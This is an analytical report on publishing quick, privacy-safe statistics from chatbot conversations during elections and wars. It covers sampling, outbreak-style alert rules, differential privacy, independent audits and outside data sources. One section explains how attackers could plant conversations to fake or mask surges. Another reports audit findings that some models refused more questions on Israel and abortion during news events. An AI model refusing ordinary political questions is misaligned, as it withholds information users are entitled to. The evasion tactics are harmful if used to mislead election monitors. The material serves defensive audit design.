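Privacy rules should therefore vary by crisis. During an election, hourly counts of voters' questions about each polling place, such as Lincoln High, are useful and endanger almost nobody. During a war, the public figures should cover large regions and whole days, and leave out escape routes, shelters, protests and ways around censorship. An aid agency that needs more detail could receive it privately, if it can keep it safe from the warring parties. People who know the area should review the list of topics first, because a developer in California may not realise that a question about a particular bakery is really about a place to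 hide.

Crisis reporting can also put users at risk through the records the developer keeps. Counting questions about protests requires a model to label each conversation, and if the developer keeps those labels, it will have a list of accounts whose users asked about protests. A government could demand that list, and no threshold or noise in the published report would protect the people on it. The developer should delete the labels as soon as it has the count.

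## Publishing fast enough to matter

In the June report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. The public version of the Index gives only monthly totals, which hide most of the spike. According to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, tax made up 0.34% of conversations in April and 0.14% in May, a ratio of about two and a half.

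Anthropic could see the spike because its software now samples conversations every day and can break them down by the hour. Each earlier Index report relied on a single seven-day sample. Data collection therefore no longer explains why election figures arrive weeks late.

### Where the time goes

Five steps add delay: collecting conversations, classifying them, reviewing the results for privacy, reviewing them for legal risk, and publishing them. Anthropic's research pilot shows how long the human steps can take. It began working with outside researchers in February 2026, analysed conversations from April and May, and published in August. In between, Anthropic and its partners revised the questions over several rounds, tried them on public data, and sent them to the legal and privacy teams. Staff then read every cluster, privacy testers had two weeks to attack the results, and the researchers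 had about 60 days to analyse them. Anthropic (2026) calls the process slow and resource-intensive.

Most of this work doesn't depend on what happens in the crisis, so a developer can do it months earlier. The times in the last column are estimates.

| Step | Before the crisis | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Choose the products, regions and sampling rate | Software draws the sample (minutes) |
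| Classification | Write the questions, test them and measure their error rates | A model labels the sample and staff check some of the flags (a few hours) |
| Privacy review | Set the smallest region, the minimum threshold and the noise | Software applies the rules; someone reads any written description (up to an hour) |
| Legal review | Agree what the company may publish and who may receive more detail | A lawyer on call handles exceptions (usually no time at all) |
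| Publication | Build the page and test the contact list | Software posts the table and a person sends any warnings (minutes) |

A developer that prepares well could publish each day's figures the next morning and warn an election office within a few hours. The slowest remaining step is having people check the flags, but skipping it would be a mistake because error rates can change during a crisis.

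### Fixed questions and new ones

Questions approved in advance can be run quickly, give results that are comparable from day to day, and are better written. Anthropic's own researchers normally rewrite a question many times over several weeks. The outside researchers couldn't do this, so they tested their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations, which are less casual. A developer preparing for the November election should therefore test its questions on its own traffic. A spring primary is a good rehearsal because it has real voters and deadlines but lower stakes.

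Fixed questions can't cover a rumour that nobody expected. Staff can write a new question in minutes, but only by skipping the usual weeks of testing. Templates solve much of this problem. In the summer, lawyers and privacy staff could approve the question "Does the user ask whether [polling place] has moved or closed?" together with the official list of polling places. When a rumour starts about the polling place at Lincoln High, staff only have to fill in the blank.

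A workable mix for an election might be a dozen fixed questions, with results published for each state every morning, and five or six templates that staff can run within an hour or two when an election office calls. The developer could also allow two entirely new questions a day. It should publish their results only as national figures, and mark them as provisional until someone has read a couple of hundred of the flagged conversations. In a war, the templates would matter more than the fixed questions, since the claims and videos that people ask about change daily.

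### What a daily sample can show

Suppose a developer samples 250,000 US conversations a day, the number Anthropic used for a whole week in September. If 0.51% are about elections or voting, the sample will contain about 1,275 of them. The standard error, the typical size of the error from sampling, is roughly the square root of that count. Here it is about 36 conversations, or 3% of the count, so the national figure would typically be off by the same percentage of its value.

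A state with 2% of the traffic would contribute 5,000 conversations. About 25 of them would concern elections, and that count would have a standard error of 20%. If interest in the election rose by 20%, the expected count would go from 25 to 30. But chance alone would produce 30 or more on about one ordinary day in five, so nobody could tell from a single day's figures that interest had risen.

The table shows how larger samples and longer periods help the developer detect smaller rises. The last column gives the smallest rise that the developer would detect four times out of five when comparing two periods of equal length, with a 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real change.

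| What the developer counts | Election conversations | Standard error | Smallest rise it would usually catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country, one day | 1,275 | 3% | 11% |
| State with 2% of traffic, one day | 25 | 20% | 95% |
| Same state, one week | 180 | 7% | 32% |
| Same state, one day, with ten times the sample | 255 | 6% | 26% |
| Same state, one day, with 17 times the sample | 430 | 5% | 20% |
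| Same state on Election Day, when the share is 5% | 250 | 6% | 27% |

A sample seventeen times as large would be about 4.2 million conversations a day. At Clio's 2024 price of about $49 per 100,000 conversations, that would cost roughly $2,000 a day, which is cheap for a large developer. The alternative is to compare two 17-day periods, which takes too long to be any use in the last week of a campaign.

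Taking 84,000 conversations from each state, instead of sampling in proportion to traffic, could be a better use of the same money. The figures for Wyoming would then be as precise as those for Ohio, if people in Wyoming have that many conversations in a day. National figures would need reweighting so that small states don't count too much.

Small samples are enough to detect large surges. The share of conversations about the election grew about tenfold between late September and Election Day, and a rise from 25 such conversations to 250 in one state would be obvious. The rise of about 20% during the spring primaries was much harder to see, and analysts found it only by pooling a month of data from several states.

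All these error margins are somewhat too small. The formula assumes conversations are independent, but one worried voter may start five of them. A larger sample also won't correct for any systematic mistakes the classifier makes.

### When to raise the alarm

Nobody can watch every question in every state, so software has to point staff to the unusual numbers. Public health agencies had the same problem with emergency room records and pharmacy sales. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) explains that they need algorithms because they have too few people to interpret all the data.

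An alert rule needs a baseline, which is the normal level, and a threshold, which is how far above normal a count must be to raise an alarm. The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is a good model for a crisis because it needs only a few days of history. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for its three main versions:

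- C1 takes the average of the previous seven days and raises an alarm if today's count is more than three standard deviations above it. (The standard deviation measures how much the daily counts vary.)
- C2 works the same way but leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and today.
- C3 adds up the amounts by which the last three days' C2 scores exceed 1, and raises an alarm if the total is above 2.

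The gap in C2 matters when a rumour builds slowly. Suppose people in a state ask 19, 31, 24, 28, 22, 33 and 25 questions about moved polling places on the seven days of a week. The average is 26 and the standard deviation is about 5, so the threshold is 41. Then a rumour starts, and the next three days bring 35, 42 and 48 questions. C1 raises no alarm on any of these days, because the higher counts enter its baseline and push the threshold up to 43 on the second day and 51 on the third. C2 still compares the third day with the original week, so its threshold stays at 41 and the count of 48 raises an alarm.

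If counts follow a bell curve and the developer knows exactly how much they vary, a threshold of three standard deviations produces a false alarm about once in 740 days. But seven days of data are too few to estimate the variation well, which raises the rate to about once in 65 days. Tracking a dozen questions in 50 states means watching 600 series, so the developer should expect about nine false alarms every day.

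A 28-day baseline would cut this to about two a day, and raising the threshold to five standard deviations would cut it to about one. *FluBreaks*, which applied the EARS rules to Google Flu Trends, tried thresholds from three to nine. A high threshold misses smaller surges, however. In the example above, five standard deviations would put the threshold at 51, and C2 would miss the rumour on the third day.

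The baseline also has to allow for regular daily and weekly patterns. Personal use of Claude rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and requests for news are most common at 7 a.m. The developer should therefore compare a Saturday with earlier Saturdays, and an hourly figure with the same hour on other days. Interest in an election grows everywhere as the vote approaches, which would set off alarms in all 50 states at once. To find a local rumour, the developer can compare a state's rise with the rise in the rest of the country.

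Before relying on any rule, the developer can add invented surges to old data and see how many the rule catches and how soon. Tokars and colleagues used artificially added data to test improvements to disease alerts.

### What thirty reports cost in privacy

Daily reports also make it harder to protect individuals. Someone who asks about voting every day for a month affects 30 counts, and under the simplest rule, basic composition, the privacy losses add up. To keep one person's total ε at 1 across 30 reports, the developer can use an ε of only 1/30 for each report. Even if the developer counts each person at most once a day, the noise must have a scale of 30, compared with 1 for a single report.

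Noise with a scale of 30 is within about 90 of zero 95% of the time. That is tolerable for a national count of 1,275, which would usually come out between 1,185 and 1,365, but it would make a state's count of 25 useless, since the result would usually fall anywhere between −65 and 115.

A more refined rule, advanced composition, allows a small chance that the guarantee fails. Henzinger and Safavi give the formula in *Securing Dynamic Data*. With a failure chance of one in a million, the rule reduces the scale for 365 daily reports from 365 to about 104, but it barely reduces the scale for 30 reports.

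The developer has better options for small states. It could count all the traffic, which would cost about $12,000 a day at Clio's 2024 price. The scale of the noise doesn't depend on how many conversations the developer counts. If the sample was one conversation in a hundred, a full count would find about 2,500 election conversations in the state, and an error of 90 would hardly matter. The developer could also publish small states' figures weekly. If it counts each person once a week, four reports need noise with a scale of only 4, and the weekly count in the sample would be up to seven times as large as the daily count.

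#### Protecting a conversation or a person

The noise would be much smaller if the developer protected single conversations. Each conversation affects only one day's count, so noise with a scale of 1 is enough for each report, however many the developer publishes.

Dwork, Naor and colleagues drew this distinction in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2010), one of the first studies of how to publish private statistics repeatedly. Their example was a website where people entered their symptoms to find out whether they might have swine flu. Most people would use it once, so protecting one visit (event-level privacy) practically protected the person. They point out that this assumption isn't reasonable for a search engine, which should protect someone's entire history (user-level privacy). Chatbots are much more like search engines. Dong, Luo and Yi note in *Continual Observation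 under User-level Differential Privacy* that the original methods for protecting whole histories gave weak guarantees of accuracy.

Dwork and colleagues also solved the problem of publishing a running total, such as the number of questions about mail ballots so far this month. A conversation on the first day affects all 30 daily totals, so if the developer adds fresh noise to each one, the noise again needs a scale of 30.

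Their method, now called the binary tree mechanism, stores noisy sums for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 days. To get the total for the first 13 days, the developer adds the sums for days 1–8, days 9–12 and day 13. A conversation on day 13 affects only six blocks, one of each length, so each block needs noise with a scale of 6.

A simpler method is to add noise to each day's count and then add up the noisy counts. The table gives the typical error (one standard deviation) of the final totals when ε is 1 and the guarantee covers one conversation.

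| Method | A total every day for 30 days | A total every minute for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every total | 42 | 61,000 |
| Noise on each new count, then addition | 8 | 290 |
| Binary tree | Up to 17 | Up to 90 |

For a month of daily reports, the simple method is best. The tree method is better only for more than about a thousand releases, which a crisis report is unlikely to need.

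It is also close to the best possible method for very long series. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that no method's largest error can grow more slowly with the number of releases. The proof applies even if the developer has all the data before it publishes anything. So the noise comes from publishing many totals, and waiting until the crisis is over to publish them would not reduce it.

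#### Counting each person once a month

The most practical way to protect people in daily reports is probably to count each person only the first time they ask about a topic each month, which would lose the election office little information. Each person then affects only one daily count per topic, so noise with a scale of 1 protects them for the whole month.

The developer then has to keep a list of who has already asked, which a government could demand. Dwork and colleagues designed what they call pan-private counters, whose stored contents reveal almost nothing about any one event even if someone seizes them, but a plain list of accounts offers no such protection. The list seems an acceptable risk for questions about polling places in an American election if the developer deletes it after the vote. It is too risky for questions about protests or escape routes, where the developer should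 instead accept more noise or publish less often.

A war has no scheduled end, so the developer can't divide a fixed privacy budget among a known number of reports. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) describes a method that gradually weakens the protection of older data. This may suit questions about the news, but it would be a poor fit for someone who asked how to desert from the army, since the secret may be just as dangerous two years later.

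### Correcting early figures

Figures published quickly will sometimes be wrong. Some conversations continue past midnight, staff find mistakes in the labels, and investigators discover that some accounts were fake. Statistical agencies have the same problem with early estimates of economic growth, so they announce in advance when they will revise them. A developer could publish a first figure the next morning and a revised one a week later. It should keep the first figure visible and explain the change. After a few months, it could also publish how much its early figures usually changed, so that an election office knows how much to trust them.

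Revising a published count also weakens privacy. If the developer reuses the same noise in the corrected count, anyone can subtract one figure from the other to find the exact change in the true count. If that count fell by one after a particular person deleted their chats, the change would reveal that they had been included. Fresh noise prevents this, but the revision then counts as another release, so 30 reports with one revision each need noise with a scale of 60. Small corrections may not be worth the extra noise.

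Anthropic's privacy threat model for its pilot doesn't cover a daily report with revisions. The company considers comparisons between studies a minor risk because each study uses its own random sample and covers its own period. It writes that it would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or supported research that follows users over time. A daily report would probably involve both.

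### Planted questions and false alarms

A public schedule also makes it easier to plant conversations that create a false surge, and an attacker needs fewer of them as the figures get more local. If the developer samples one conversation in a hundred, an attacker would need about 25,000 conversations a day to raise the national election count by 20%, but only about 500 to do the same in a state with 2% of the traffic. Raising a county's full count of questions about Lincoln High from 12 to 340 would take 328.

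Counting people instead of conversations forces the attacker to use hundreds of accounts. Excluding accounts less than a month old makes the attack slower and more expensive, but also excludes real voters who have just signed up. Staff can look for near-identical wording, and the developer can keep its exact alert thresholds secret.

An attacker could also hide a real surge by inflating the baseline. In the earlier example, 60 planted questions on the last day of the baseline week would raise the C2 threshold from 41 to 103, so the rumour would go unnoticed. The planted burst would probably set off its own alarm, so staff should investigate it and remove that day from the baseline.

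Some traffic is misleading without anyone intending it to be. Once a newspaper reports that people are asking a chatbot about Lincoln High, its readers will ask about it too, and reporters will test the chatbot's answers. Counts taken after the first public report therefore partly measure the publicity from that report.

A false alarm can do harm during a vote. Most voters may first hear of a moved polling place from a headline about a surge of questions over it, and some may go to the wrong place or stay at home. A losing candidate could cite the surge as evidence that officials had confused voters on purpose. An exaggerated title for the cluster of questions could make the harm worse.

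Private warnings are much safer than public ones. If the developer calls the county election office about a surge that turns out to be nothing, the office loses ten minutes. The developer can use a low threshold for private calls, perhaps three standard deviations, and a higher one for public announcements. Public announcements should also wait until staff have read some of the conversations and the office has confirmed the facts. They should begin with the correct information, such as "Lincoln High is open until 8 p.m.", before mentioning any rumour.

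When warnings are private, outsiders can't tell whether the developer warned every county equally or ignored some. After the polls close, the developer could publish a list of all its warnings, including the false alarms, with the time of each call and the count that prompted it.

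## Letting outsiders ask questions and check the answers

If a developer publishes a list of its election warnings, outsiders still have to trust the counts behind them. They would have more reason to if someone outside the company had chosen the questions, watched the counting, or collected other data for comparison.

### Five ways to share control

The table shows who would normally control each part of the work under five arrangements.

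| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Who computes the answer | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset of conversations | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody |
| Outsiders' questions, run by the company | Outsiders, with the company's approval | The company | The company, within agreed limits |
| Secure data room | Outsiders, within agreed rules | Outsiders, on the company's data | Whoever checks what leaves the room |
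| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary, for election offices and others | The company or the intermediary | The intermediary |
| Inspection by a regulator | The regulator | The regulator, or the company under supervision | The regulator |

A secure data room is a locked computer system in which approved people can analyse sensitive records but take out only approved totals. OpenAI used one in its 2025 study of ChatGPT to link usage to categories of job and education, according to a summary on the site Empirical Economics of AI. A similar room could let an outside analyst read a few hundred conversations about Lincoln High and check whether the classifier labelled them correctly, which can't be done from published totals. Because a stranger would be reading people's chats, the developer would need users' consent or very strict rules about who may enter.

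An intermediary, such as a university or a nonprofit, would spare an election office from sending the same question to every company. It could also add up the companies' replies before publishing, so that no company learned a rival's numbers. *Public AI Data Flywheel*, a plan for a public store of donated chats, considers a similar small-scale arrangement in which vetted parties would get controlled access to some material through OpenMined's privacy software. An intermediary that depends on developers for data or money may be reluctant to annoy them, so it would need other funding.

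A regulator with the legal power to inspect could make the company's engineers run a count while the regulator's staff watched, then have them run it again with a different definition. This is probably the strongest check on a company that wants to hide something. But inspections are slow, and the government may have a stake in the crisis. For example, voters could reasonably object if ministers learned before the opposition which polling places people were worried about.

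### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

Anthropic believes its pilot was the first time outside researchers ran public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The pilot followed one of the designs Nicholas proposed in 2024, in which researchers submit questions and the company runs them.

The pilot began in February 2026 with three groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with a rough first attempt.

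Each group proposed its research questions and the facets needed to answer them. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording and assessed the legal risks, but say they didn't steer the groups away from unflattering findings. The groups then tried their facets on WildChat, where they could compare the labels with the actual conversations.

Anthropic ran the facets on about 250,000 conversations for each group, at its own expense. Stanford and Oxford received results from Claude.ai chats. METR's results came from Claude Code users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and covered a period when Anthropic released a new Claude model. All the conversations came from Free, Pro and Max accounts, so the studies exclude business and API customers.

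The contracts let Anthropic review the research for accuracy, user privacy, Anthropic's confidential information, and information that could help people break its rules. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups described its tool. The groups could otherwise publish whatever they found. Anthropic also released the exact outputs the groups had received, so anyone can check their reading of the data.

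Before sharing the outputs, Anthropic altered or removed open-ended clusters that covered 4.28% of conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR. It told the groups which clusters it had changed and why. The Oxford figure excludes one facet that Anthropic withdrew entirely because of its wording.

Although small for a study of everyday use, these shares are large for a study of misuse. Stanford's 4.28% is more than 10,000 conversations. Anthropic's September election sample was about the same size and contained roughly five conversations that broke its election rules. A redaction of this size could therefore remove every conversation that an outside team studying election misuse was looking for.

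Anthropic says it withheld only clusters about getting around its safeguards, but the Stanford group writes in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for not complying with its usage policies. Someone who read only the Stanford paper might think that the data contained no misuse.

### What the three teams found

Shao and colleagues studied 249,834 conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. A model rated each task by how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see the result and how much damage it could do. It rated 44% of the tasks as consequential and another 12% as high-stakes. Legal and financial guidance ranked highest, with about 24% of its conversations in the high-stakes group.

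Anthropic summarised this as over half of Claude conversations involving consequential tasks. But the paper's percentages exclude the 34% of conversations that contained no task to rate. As a share of all conversations, the figure is about 37%. The paper's finding that Claude actively teaches in 67% of conversations similarly excludes those in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. Including them lowers the figure to about 47%. Multiplying the headline shares by Claude's total traffic would therefore give numbers 40 to 50% too high.

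People directed the work, with Claude assisting, in 72% of conversations. Almost half of conversations (49.7%) contained friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and users tried to fix it in 78.7% of those. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. A developer that samples replies instead of conversations would therefore overrepresent high-stakes conversations relative to trivial ones by a factor of about two.

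The study's main weakness is the accuracy of its labels. For each facet, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with a Claude model's. The model was right 56% of the time at first, so they rewrote the instructions until it got everything right on the same conversations. Even with ten fresh conversations, a labeller that is right three-quarters of the time would get a perfect score about once in eighteen attempts. The team also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations, but mainly to see whether the answers were spread across the categories, which doesn't show that they were correct.

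The researchers also couldn't check the labels on the real data. The labelling model attributed 38.6% of the friction to Claude alone, 19.4% to the user alone, and the rest to both. That doesn't look like favouritism, but the labelling model and Claude are both Anthropic's, and nobody outside the company could read the disputed cases.

The other two groups had only early results in August. Oxford found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. It also found that patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of web browsing. These are correlations, so Claude may have been warm because the user was cheerful, rather than the user being cheerful because Claude was warm.

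To estimate how much time Claude Code saves, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and compared this with how long the task took with different models. Newer models seemed to save significantly more time than older ones. METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. This check is useful, but the estimates could all be double the true times and still be correlated with them.

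### How independent was it, and could it serve a crisis?

The outside groups had substantial control over the questions, although Anthropic's lawyers could have refused one. They had almost no control over the computing, because Anthropic drew the samples, ran its own tool and used its own model to label the conversations. The groups could publish what they liked about the data they received, but Anthropic had the final say on which data to give them.

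Anthropic was probably right that the clusters in the Oxford facet were misleading, and it disclosed that it had withdrawn the facet. But a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing result could give the same reason, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. When a result seems unreliable but reveals nothing private or dangerous, the company should release it with a warning.

Anthropic also chose the participants and picked groups it already trusted, which is sensible for a first attempt. If access becomes permanent, someone else should help choose the researchers, because those who hope to be invited back may avoid awkward questions.

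The process took about six months, far too long for an election office that needs to correct a rumour. Even counting from the last day of Stanford's data, the results took about three months to appear, longer than any of Anthropic's own election figures took.

A faster version would need outside partners who had signed agreements months before the vote. They would choose the fixed questions in the summer and receive each day's table at the same time as the company's executives. The partners could publish the table two hours later unless the company objected on privacy or security grounds, and the company would have to put any objection on a public list. The company would still do the computing, but it would lose most of its power to withhold unfavorable results. Longer studies like Stanford's could follow the election and look for what the daily tables had missed.

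Even a perfect version of this at Anthropic would cover a small part of the public. In a June Pew survey, 6% of American adults said they used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini (Novak, 2026, *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*).

### Conversations that outsiders already have

The AI Observatory, which pools donated conversations, does not need permission from any developer. According to Guo, it has 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, containing 85,633 exchanges, each a prompt and its reply. The conversations involve 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

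The Observatory's collection is too small to follow a crisis, but outsiders can use it to test a company's methods. Developers often filter their data before counting anything, for instance by keeping only conversations about work. An outsider can apply the same filter to the Observatory's conversations and read what it removes. If the filter removes half of the questions about voting, readers should know that before they use the company's figures on politics.

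WildChat is much larger. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT models through the website Hugging Face, and users had to agree twice to have their conversations published. The first version contains 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). A later version runs to at least July 2025, but it still can't be used to follow a crisis as it happens. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users are probably more technical and more "online" than average.

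Open data can also reveal subjects that companies leave out of their reports. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent usage reports from two AI companies don't mention erotic content. WildChat has a tag for explicit conversations, and *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* filtered them out before drawing its sample.

Other researchers collect conversations that people chose to post publicly. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered these from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude. People seem to share longer conversations than they usually have. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) reports an average of 6.9 exchanges per conversation in ShareChat, compared with 3.3 in WildChat. A voter who asks one question about a polling place and gets a good answer has little reason to post it.

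The French government collects conversations itself through *compar:IA* (2026), a service where people try different models and vote on the answers. It publishes the prompts, replies and votes as open data. An election office could do something similar by putting a chatbot on its own website. It would see voters' questions immediately, without asking a developer for them, but only from people who had found the official site.

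### Panels, web traffic and surveys

Panels are the best independent source on what ordinary people ask, because the same people share their conversations for months. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, published in October 2026, used the largest academic panel. It analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by 65,689 American adults.

In the Rutgers panel data, 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. This category differs considerably from politics, public policy and social issues, for which Anthropic reported 5.75%. Of the political conversations in the Rutgers data, 53% concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% (about 3.4% of all conversations) concerned society at large.

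Even this panel is too small for local monitoring. It averages about 65,000 conversations a week, and Georgia has roughly 3% of the US population, so about 2,000 of those conversations would come from Georgia. If election questions were as common on ChatGPT as on Claude in September 2026, about ten of the 2,000 would concern the election. The panel would clearly show a national surge, but almost certainly not a rumour about one Georgia polling place.

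The Rutgers figures came out more than three months after the last conversation, but panels can be much faster. MFour (2026), a market research company that sells such data to brands, collected more than a million ChatGPT conversations between 20 April and 11 May 2026, or about 45,000 a day. At September's rate, about 230 of each day's conversations would be about elections, enough to publish a useful national figure the next morning. MFour's announcement is advertising, so a buyer should check who is on its panel and how many of them are active.

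Some panels also ask people why they are using a chatbot, which is rarely clear from logs. Brown, a researcher at the company Dscout, describes a project in which researchers asked 2,000 people arriving at ChatGPT or Gemini if they could follow along. During an election, a few hundred such interviews might reveal where voters had heard a rumour.

Volunteers differ from other users, however, and they choose what to hand over. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI, and had 145 left after removing role-play and very short chats. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) adds that people may behave differently because they know researchers are watching. A propaganda team is very unlikely to join a panel.

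Companies that measure web traffic can count visits to chatbot sites, which helps show how visits are split between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but they can't normally see what people ask. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a study that put AI chatbots and similar tools at 2.9% of all time spent online. A figure like that could show that use had doubled on the first day of a war, but not whether people were looking for news or for somewhere to shelter.

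Surveys cover users of every chatbot and people who use none, but respondents forget, guess, or predict their own behaviour badly. In February 2026, 39% of US voters told pollsters they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections, according to Metaxa and Engler. After the midterms, 8% of US adults told Pew they had used one in connection with the elections. The questions and the people surveyed differed, but the gap is large enough to make any forecast based on intentions doubtful.

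| Source | What it covers | Possible speed | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | Conversations from people who opted in or posted them | Months or years | Technical users; chats worth sharing |
| Standing panel | Tens of thousands of users, usually of one or two chatbots | One day | People willing to be watched |
| Web traffic | Visits and time, but not topics | About a day | May miss phone apps and API use |
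| Survey | All adults and all chatbots | Days or weeks | Memory, wording and guesses |

The speeds are estimates for a project that is already running. A project that starts after the crisis begins will be much slower because it first has to recruit people and get their consent.

### Asking the chatbots directly

Output audits are useful partly because users seldom question what a chatbot tells them. In the Rutgers panel, only 0.22% of political conversations included a request for evidence, and in only 0.36% did the user mention a source from elsewhere. A developer that relied on user complaints to find errors would miss nearly all of its chatbot's wrong answers about polling places.

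Most audits test a model once. Metaxa and Engler argue for continuous monitoring, since nobody can find out today what a chatbot would have answered last week. Their project, AI Watchman, automatically asks the same questions about hundreds of topics every week. Its early results suggest that GPT-4.1 refused more questions about Israel in August 2025, during the attacks on Gaza. A month later, as Texas debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion for about a week. The researchers can't prove why the models changed, but an audit that began after the news broke would have had no baseline.

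Models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so Metaxa and Engler recommend asking it 15 to 25 times. If a chatbot gives the wrong polling place one time in ten, a single test has a 10% chance of catching the error, while 20 tests have an 88% chance of catching it at least once. Repeating questions makes testing expensive, since asking five chatbots about 300 topics, 20 times each, takes 30,000 answers a week in one language alone. Metaxa and Engler also want legal protection for auditors, because they expect some AI companies to sue, as some social media companies have done.

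Several teams audited chatbots during the 2026 midterms. The political scientist Adam Berinsky and the computer scientist Chara Podimata built MIT's LLM Election Observatory, which tracks how popular chatbots answer election questions and where they get their information. They discussed it on CNN on 1 November, two days before the vote, according to MIT News' *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms*. An audit running by then can still help an election office.

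Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the last 18 days of the campaign. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model for each race each day. Most pairs of models shared fewer than a tenth of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were government websites, mostly state election offices, while Claude relied on news, Wikipedia and polls and almost never cited government sites. If the same pattern holds for questions about where to vote, a correction on an official website would probably reach GPT's users sooner than Claude's. An election office might do better to call a news agency if it wants to reach Claude's users.

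Chatbots increasingly remember their users, so a test from a blank account may not show what a real voter sees. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) describes a study in which 160 people in five states put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts between 31 October and 3 November, twice with memory on and twice with it off. AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI then rated the political slant of each answer. In a Nieman Lab item with the same title, Tameez (2026) reported that ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, but that the structure of its answers differed significantly with memory on.

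That result was public on 10 November, a week after the vote, and Miyazaki and Thompson published two days later. Anthropic took 30 days to publish its Election Day figures. The outsiders were faster partly because they needed nobody's approval and had no private user data to protect.

### Checking a company's own numbers

An auditor can test a count by planting conversations with known contents. For example, the list of polling places that a developer agrees to monitor could include ten that don't exist. The auditor secretly picks four of them and has 60 accounts ask about each. No real voter will ask about an invented polling place, so the correct counts are 60 for each of the four and zero for the other six.

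If the classifier catches 90% of real cases, each of the four should have a count of about 54. Chance and a small amount of privacy noise would usually keep the published number between 49 and 59. A count of 20 would mean the system was missing most of the questions, and a large count for one of the other six would mean it was counting questions that weren't there.

This works only if the developer counts all the traffic. If the developer sampled one conversation in a hundred, the auditor would need about 6,000 conversations per school to get the same result. The auditor's accounts should be old enough that the developer doesn't exclude them as suspicious, and the conversations should use phrasings from real voters, which a panel could supply. The developer has to permit such tests in general, without knowing the dates or the schools.

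An auditor could also repeat the count. The developer would store each day's sample for a few weeks, along with the program and the exact model version, and publish a digital fingerprint of them that day so that it couldn't replace them later without being detected. The auditor could then rerun the program on that sample. The totals for fixed categories should be almost identical, but open-ended clusters will differ even if nobody has done anything wrong.

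Drawing a new sample from the same day tests whether the developer chose the first one fairly. If 0.51% of that day's conversations concern elections, two random samples of 250,000 will each contain about 1,275 election conversations. These counts will usually differ by less than 100, so a gap of 300 would need an explanation. The auditor should also label the sample with another company's model, as Princeton did with its two judges, because rerunning the same model will repeat the same mistakes.

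A government could demand a stored sample, so the developer should delete it on a fixed date. Planted conversations are the safer test in a war because they don't require anyone to keep real people's questions.

Panels offer a third check, using real conversations. If panel members agree, an auditor can label its own copies of their chats, then ask the developer to label the same chats with the classifier behind its published figures. Disagreements show where the classifier fails, and any chat the developer can't find points to a gap in coverage. The auditor should name the accounts only after the developer has published its figures, so that the developer can't give them special treatment.

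Outsiders can already make a rougher comparison on their own. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives regularly updated figures on personal ChatGPT accounts from July 2024 to September 2026, which covers the whole year of the Rutgers panel. The levels may differ because panel members aren't typical users, but the trends should be similar. If one source showed a subject doubling while the other showed no change, someone should find out why.

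An auditor also needs to know what the company counted but decided not to publish. The developer's system could automatically record every question staff run during a crisis, when they ran it, and whether the company published the answer. The auditor could read the full record immediately, and the public could read it after the crisis with only the dangerous details removed. The auditor could then see, for example, if staff had counted wrong polling-place answers on the Monday before the vote and never released the count.

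## How social media monitoring tools failed

CrowdTangle was a website that showed in real time which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were getting the most likes, comments and shares. It gave election officials roughly the same view of Facebook that a crisis report would give them of chatbots. Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded it in 2011, and Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free. Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

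Other tools stayed open but gave wrong numbers, slowly stopped measuring what they were built to measure, or left out whatever embarrassed the company. The figures a developer publishes on chatbot use could fail in all of these ways, and outsiders would find the failures harder to notice.

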